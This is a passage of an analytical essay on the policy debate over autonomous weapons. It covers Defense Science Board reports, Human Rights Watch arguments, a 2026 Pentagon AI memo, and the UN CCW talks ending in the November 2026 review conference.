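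This limitation matters because much of the public's opposition rests on a moral principle rather than a prediction about performance. Human Rights Watch cited a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, in which 56 percent opposed developing and using fully autonomous weapons. The most common reason, given by 34 percent of all respondents, was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Whether or not they are right, their objection does not come from misperceiving the technology, and a communications plan about audit trails does not address it.

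Soldiers may also oppose autonomous weapons. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans that Human Rights Watch also cited, 68 percent of those with a view opposed the move toward such weapons, and the figure among active-duty personnel was 73 percent. A sample of that size can't have included many active-duty troops, so the second figure is weak evidence, but it does make it harder to attribute the opposition to civilians influenced by films.

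The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Human Rights Watch applied the precautionary principle from environmental law, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying affordable measures to prevent serious or irreversible harm. It argued that treaty negotiations cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, and that states would be reluctant to give up weapons they had already paid for. The Defense Science Board thought delay in adopting autonomy was the greater danger. It called adversaries' use of autonomy "inevitable" and expected many of them to have looser policies on lethal systems.

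The Board's position is a good argument for building defenses against autonomous weapons, which the panel also recommended, but a less convincing one for owning such weapons, since the best counter to an enemy's swarm may be a jammer. Human Rights Watch's position also has a weakness, because prevention has few drawbacks only if the states that matter join the treaty and obey it. The group hoped that stigma would influence states that stayed out.

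### What better testing could settle

The Board and the campaigners agreed about testing more than either acknowledged. In their 2013 review, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic doubted that anyone could recreate a realistic battlefield with an enemy who keeps adapting. They thought it would be very difficult, "if not impossible," to prove in advance that a weapon would always protect civilians as the law requires. The Board had similar doubts about such proofs, but it concluded that the Pentagon should test differently and keep testing, whereas the campaigners concluded that the Pentagon should not build the weapon.

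Human soldiers don't meet the standard of "all circumstances", so a fairer test would compare the machine with the people it might replace. Better testing could then help with the first legal objection, that machines cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians. Human Rights Watch argued that telling them apart requires judging intention from tone of voice, facial expression and body language, and called it "not credible" to assume that a solution would be found. That was a forecast about technology in 2016, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so this part of the campaigners' case depends most on new evidence.

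Proportionality is harder to test, partly because of timing. Some lawyers argue that a commander can weigh civilian harm against military advantage before launching the weapon. Human Rights Watch replied that the legal judgment depends on conditions at the time of the attack, and that a commander who decides earlier has to rely on the manufacturer's predictions. Good test data would improve those predictions. The data would help a great deal when the weapon attacks within minutes in an area the commander has just observed, and much less when it searches for days.

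Testing could also narrow the gap in accountability without closing it. Human Rights Watch doubted that holding commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes would close the gap, because a machine has no criminal intent and its mistake may not count as a crime. Victims who sued would face the immunity that protects governments and many of their contractors. If tests had shown that a weapon often misidentified buses, a commander who used it near a bus station could hardly claim to be surprised when it hit one. The Board's permanent record would help investigators find out what had happened. But neither the tests nor the record would settle who is guilty when a well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody expected.

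Human Rights Watch made a different kind of objection, based on dignity. It argued that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what it means to end one, so letting it decide to kill is wrong however accurate it is. It quoted Christof Heyns, then the UN expert on extrajudicial killings, who held that if such weapons are morally unacceptable, nothing can justify using them, "no matter the level of technical competence."

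The best reply is that this principle could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose tests showed that soldiers killed twice as many civilians as an autonomous weapon did in the same situations. Anyone who still insisted on a human decision would have to explain to the families of the additional victims why it was worth those deaths. The campaigners mostly avoid this choice by doubting that it will arise. They also argue that weapons with a human operator can be just as precise. That is plausible when the operator has time to decide and a working radio link, but the Board most wanted autonomy for situations with neither.

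Testing could show whether the supposed trade-off is real, but not how much weight to give dignity. One objection gets stronger as the machines improve. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch warned that leaders who no longer have to risk their own troops may go to war more readily, with civilians bearing more of the harm. The Defense Science Board raised the same possibility in 2016, when it listed among its difficult questions whether saving lives could leave the United States "less deterred from pursuit of foreign policy objectives." It did not indicate whether it would welcome this. Zenko, in the Council on Foreign Relations post on the study, left the matter to elected leaders.

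### The 2026 AI memo

The dispute over speed and restraint returned in a much blunter form on 9 January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now called itself, issued a memo setting out a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven fast-moving projects, one of which would develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." The department would aim to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute.

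Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment. In AI research it means getting a system to do what people intend, but in a memo about bureaucracy it could also mean agreement between offices. If he meant it in the AI sense, he was telling the department to accept some risk that its AI would not do what people intended.

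Parts of Hegseth's memo resemble the Board's advice. The 2016 panel wrote that "speed matters" and that the time from concept to first fielding should be the main measure of performance. Like Hegseth, it wanted modular software, constant experiments in the field and faster use of commercial technology. But the memo does not mention the Board, and there is no evidence that the reports influenced it. Hegseth credited a presidential executive order and the administration's AI action plan, and cited the pace of commercial AI as a reason for urgency. These are enough to explain the memo without the Board's influence.

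The differences are at least as important. The Defense Science Board called trust "core" to wider adoption and wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department had to eliminate "blockers." The memo calls for experiments and user feedback, but it does not discuss whether operators should trust the systems or how they would know when to stop trusting them. The charge of putting adoption before restraint fits this memo considerably better than either of the Board's reports.

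Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (March 2026) made that charge against the Pentagon, again without mentioning the Board. It responded to a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. On 27 February Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk," and the Pentagon soon signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI that permitted "any lawful use." Hegseth had called in his memo for this phrase in all the department's contracts for AI services. The phrase makes the law the only limit on how the military uses a company's product, so a moral objection that goes beyond existing law, such as the one based on dignity, would not restrict that use.

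Human Rights Watch also wrote that the January memo had "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The memo's public text does not remove that requirement, and it mentions neither human judgment nor Directive 3000.09, where the requirement appears. But it refers to a classified annex, which might contain more.

The worry behind the claim is still reasonable. Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo, and the new board could perhaps waive parts of the directive, since it is a department policy rather than a statute. The memo does not exempt rules about weapons from either the order or the board's power to waive.

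## The reports in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

A government can waive its own directives, which is one reason to want a treaty. Campaigners have mostly sought one through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, moved to a formal group of governmental experts in 2017, and held a review conference in November 2026. The United States had more reason than any other state to bring the Defense Science Board's reports into these talks, but it did not cite the Board in any of the five working papers it submitted between 2017 and 2019. A Washington think tank cited the Board in a footnote.

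### A footnote on "levels of autonomy"

In February 2015, two months before the second expert meeting, Scharre and Horowitz published *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* to try to give states, activists and militaries a common vocabulary. Scharre had been one of the opening speakers on technology at the first meeting, according to *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts*, an archive of the speeches from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

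The two analysts observed that writers on autonomy often describe "levels" that "rarely match up," and that this had led the Board to reject the idea of levels in its 2012 report. This slightly simplifies the Board's reasons, since the Board mainly objected that such scales misled designers. A second footnote cites the Pentagon memo that commissioned the Board's later study, but only as evidence that militaries were becoming more interested in autonomy.

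Scharre and Horowitz proposed three separate dimensions in place of levels: how much control a person has while the machine is running, how complex the machine is, and what task it performs. A toaster and a land mine are both simple devices that run without a person, but the mine's task is far more dangerous. For weapons, they considered choosing the specific target the most important task. They defined an autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage targets that no human has specifically decided to engage. This definition excludes a homing missile fired at a known aircraft but includes the radar-hunting Harpy and probably the "encapsulated torpedo mine," a sea mine that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes.

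They concluded that demanding a legally binding ban before understanding the weapons was "putting the cart before the horse." The Board's report supports only the step of discarding levels of autonomy, and they did not cite it for their conclusion about a ban. A campaigner for a ban could accept that step just as easily.

### What the American papers cited instead

Several of the Board's ideas appear in the American papers. *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) urged delegates not to "articulate specific levels of autonomy," though its reason was that new technology would soon make such categories obsolete. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) said that computers might perform some functions better, while people should perform others. It also called for realistic tests that include enemy action and look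 for unexpected behavior in complex environments.

This is weak evidence of influence. Most of the 2018 paper summarizes Directive 3000.09, which the government credited to a Pentagon working group that had reviewed past uses of autonomy. The working group may have read the Board's 2012 report, which came out before the directive, but the United States did not mention it. Other people had reached similar conclusions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), a report on an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), noted that nobody had standard methods for testing autonomous systems. The Board criticized the Pentagon's test methods two years later.

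The United States told delegates that failures like the Patriot shootings often result from operator error and that better training could prevent them. In 2012, however, the Board had put more of the blame on design.

No delegation seems to have explained why it left the Board out, so the reasons have to be inferred. American officials were willing to cite more than formal policy. The notes to the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) include manufacturers' product pages, an Army strategy and a Wikipedia article about a remotely operated gun mount. But on the question of how much say people must have, they had a directive that binds the Pentagon, and a committee's advice would have added little to it. They also got into the habit of citing their own papers, and the United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) refers readers to the government's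 earlier working papers.

The Defense Science Board's reports also suited the talks poorly because they were mostly about acquiring and testing non-lethal systems. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), noted that UN discussion had centered on lethal weapons, though military AI extends well beyond them. A diplomat looking in the 2016 study for a position on those weapons would have found a summary of the directive and a proposal for a lethal minefield. The proposal would not have helped the American delegation, which had told the CCW in April 2016 that US policy "neither encourages nor prohibits" such weapons, according to the campaign coordinator Mary Wareham's account of the meeting (Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*).

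### Human judgment, human control and teaming

"Meaningful human control" was the main common ground at the first meeting, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*. Two years later, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) described broad agreement that people must keep some control, but less clarity about what kind and how much. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took the fairly strict position that people should control the selection of targets and every individual attack. Even Pakistan, which wanted a ban, said that the phrase "meaningful human control" did not settle the technological, legal and moral requirements.

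The United States preferred its directive's wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." At the end of the 2016 meeting, the German chair, Michael Biontino, proposed "appropriate human involvement" as a compromise, a phrase Wareham called awkward.

The United States made its best argument for "judgment" over "control" in 2018. An operator might control every part of a weapon but exercise almost no judgment, pressing a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. Taking control away from a person can also serve that person's intentions. The Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed, which is presumably what the pilot wants.

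The button example is a good objection to requiring control alone, but a weaker one to requiring *meaningful* control, since the adjective is presumably there to exclude operators who approve strikes by reflex. The government also objected that people interpret "human control" differently, but the same is true of "appropriate." Sauer, in *Stopping Killer Robots*, pointed out that the directive leaves open what the word means. The government called this flexibility an advantage, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function. It added that the directive reflected "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" programmed to make targeting "decisions."

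The two camps are closer on why control matters. The United States wrote that control could help people follow the law but should not be "an end in itself." ICRC (2019) also presented human control as a way to ensure compliance with the law, and to satisfy ethical concerns. The American position mostly leaves out these ethical concerns, including the objection based on dignity.

The Board's concept of human-machine teaming sets no minimum for the human role, so it is not really a third position in this dispute. It is closest to the American standard, which also lets that role vary from function to function.

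The Board proposed a minefield in which torpedoes would attack ships that match a stored signature. It looks reasonable as human-machine teaming, because people would choose the waters and build the database of signatures, while the torpedoes would listen where no operator can. It might also satisfy the American standard if a commander picked waters with little civilian traffic, had good test results, and limited how long the torpedoes stayed active. It would fail the campaign's standard because nobody would control the individual attacks.

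Scharre and Horowitz, however, argued that one strict standard, a set of minimum requirements for human control proposed by a group of academics and activists, would ban kinds of weapons that armies have used since the catapult. Someone who fires at a distant target often cannot see what is there at the moment of impact. A workable rule would need a basis for accepting this but not the minefield, perhaps how long the weapon searches and over how large an area.

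In 2019 the CCW's members did agree that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force, as CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) reports. This principle was probably easier to accept because it doesn't choose between the standards. The United States had argued all along that commanders are responsible for any weapon they use, however autonomous.

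### Why a design framework does not supply a legal threshold

A treaty that restricts autonomous weapons has to specify which weapons it covers. The United States explained in 2017 that a legal definition is generally written for a particular rule. The CCW's protocol on mines, for instance, defines a "remotely-delivered mine" to establish which mines its restrictions apply to. The Board's framework was not written for such a rule. States that distrust each other also need a test that gives the same result whoever applies it, but two competent designers could apply the framework differently without either being wrong.

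Engineers and lawyers also have reasons to define autonomy differently. The Board's 2016 distinction between automated and autonomous systems makes sense for planning tests, but the ICRC deliberately ignored it. The ICRC's working definition covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, whether people call it "highly automated" or "fully autonomous," because both raise the same legal and ethical questions. A defensive gun that follows fixed rules therefore meets the ICRC's definition but not the Board's.

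Some participants at the ICRC's 2016 meeting thought its definition was too broad for regulation, since it includes weapons that states already consider lawful. The American delegation made a similar point the following month. *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) said that existing defenses such as Patriot and the Navy's Aegis were not "lethal autonomous weapons." Yet in 2018 the U.S. government listed both among "defensive autonomous weapon systems" when giving examples of sensible autonomy. The statements can be reconciled, because the CCW's mandate concerns emerging technology, but they show how much a government's use of the label depends on its purpose.

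Another difficulty is that the law of war mostly governs how people use a weapon. In the United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the government argued that the law does not require a weapon to work out whether its target is a military objective. The people who use it have to comply. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) distinguishes three uses of autonomous functions:

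- A missile guides itself to an air defense system that the operator has already chosen to attack.
- Sensors assess a possible target, and the operator weighs the assessment with other information before deciding.
- A commander activates a weapon that selects targets the commander did not know about, such as incoming rockets.

The American government thought all three uses could be lawful, including the third, which it compared to laying anti-tank mines at a mountain pass. But it warned that a weapon developed for the first use might cause unanticipated problems in the third. So a designer could divide the work well for the intended mission, and someone could still use the weapon unlawfully later.

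For weapons that work like mines, the government recommended considering precautions such as warnings, monitoring and self-deactivation. The Board's minefield could include self-deactivation fairly easily, but warnings would reveal a covert minefield, and monitoring torpedoes under water is difficult. The Pentagon might also have avoided its own special review because, as the United States told delegates, Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines. Lawyers would have to decide whether a torpedo that pursues ships is still a "mine", and knowing how well its designers divided the work would not help them much.

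One speaker at the ICRC meeting proposed looking at which parts of the targeting process people had delegated, which is close to the Board's approach. The speaker thought problems would begin when people delegated too many. The hard part for a treaty is deciding how many is too many, which is partly a moral question.

### The November 2026 review conference

States have not agreed on an answer. In September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted a report that Løvold called heavily watered down (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

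The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers, including the European Union, and prevented formal negotiations all week. Delegates had to negotiate informally instead. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Britain's resistance is a little surprising, since by 2014 it had a national policy that weapons would "always be under human control."

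*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), in The Straits Times, reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal by Friday evening, as the talks ran past their deadline. Løvold described how the text was cut back overnight. A proposed protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by 3:30 both had been removed. Advice on dividing tasks between people and machines would not have resolved the dispute, which was about whether to have binding rules at all.

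Negotiators announced the result at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. States will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under international humanitarian law, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision doesn't specify whether the instrument will be binding. A Brazilian diplomat said that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which had wanted rules, softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

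Løvold blamed both Russia and the United States. Russia appears to have made the decisive objections that night, but the American position had been clear for years. In 2018 the United States had asked states to encourage innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" these technologies.

Supporters of a treaty could now leave the CCW, as Løvold urged. Wareham pointed out in 2016 that the treaties banning antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions both came from separate negotiations after the CCW failed to produce strong rules. But the United States never joined the cluster munitions treaty and does not consider itself bound by its prohibitions, and it could also stay out of an autonomous weapons treaty made the same way. If states stay in the CCW, Russia and the United States can each veto whatever the experts propose in 2028.
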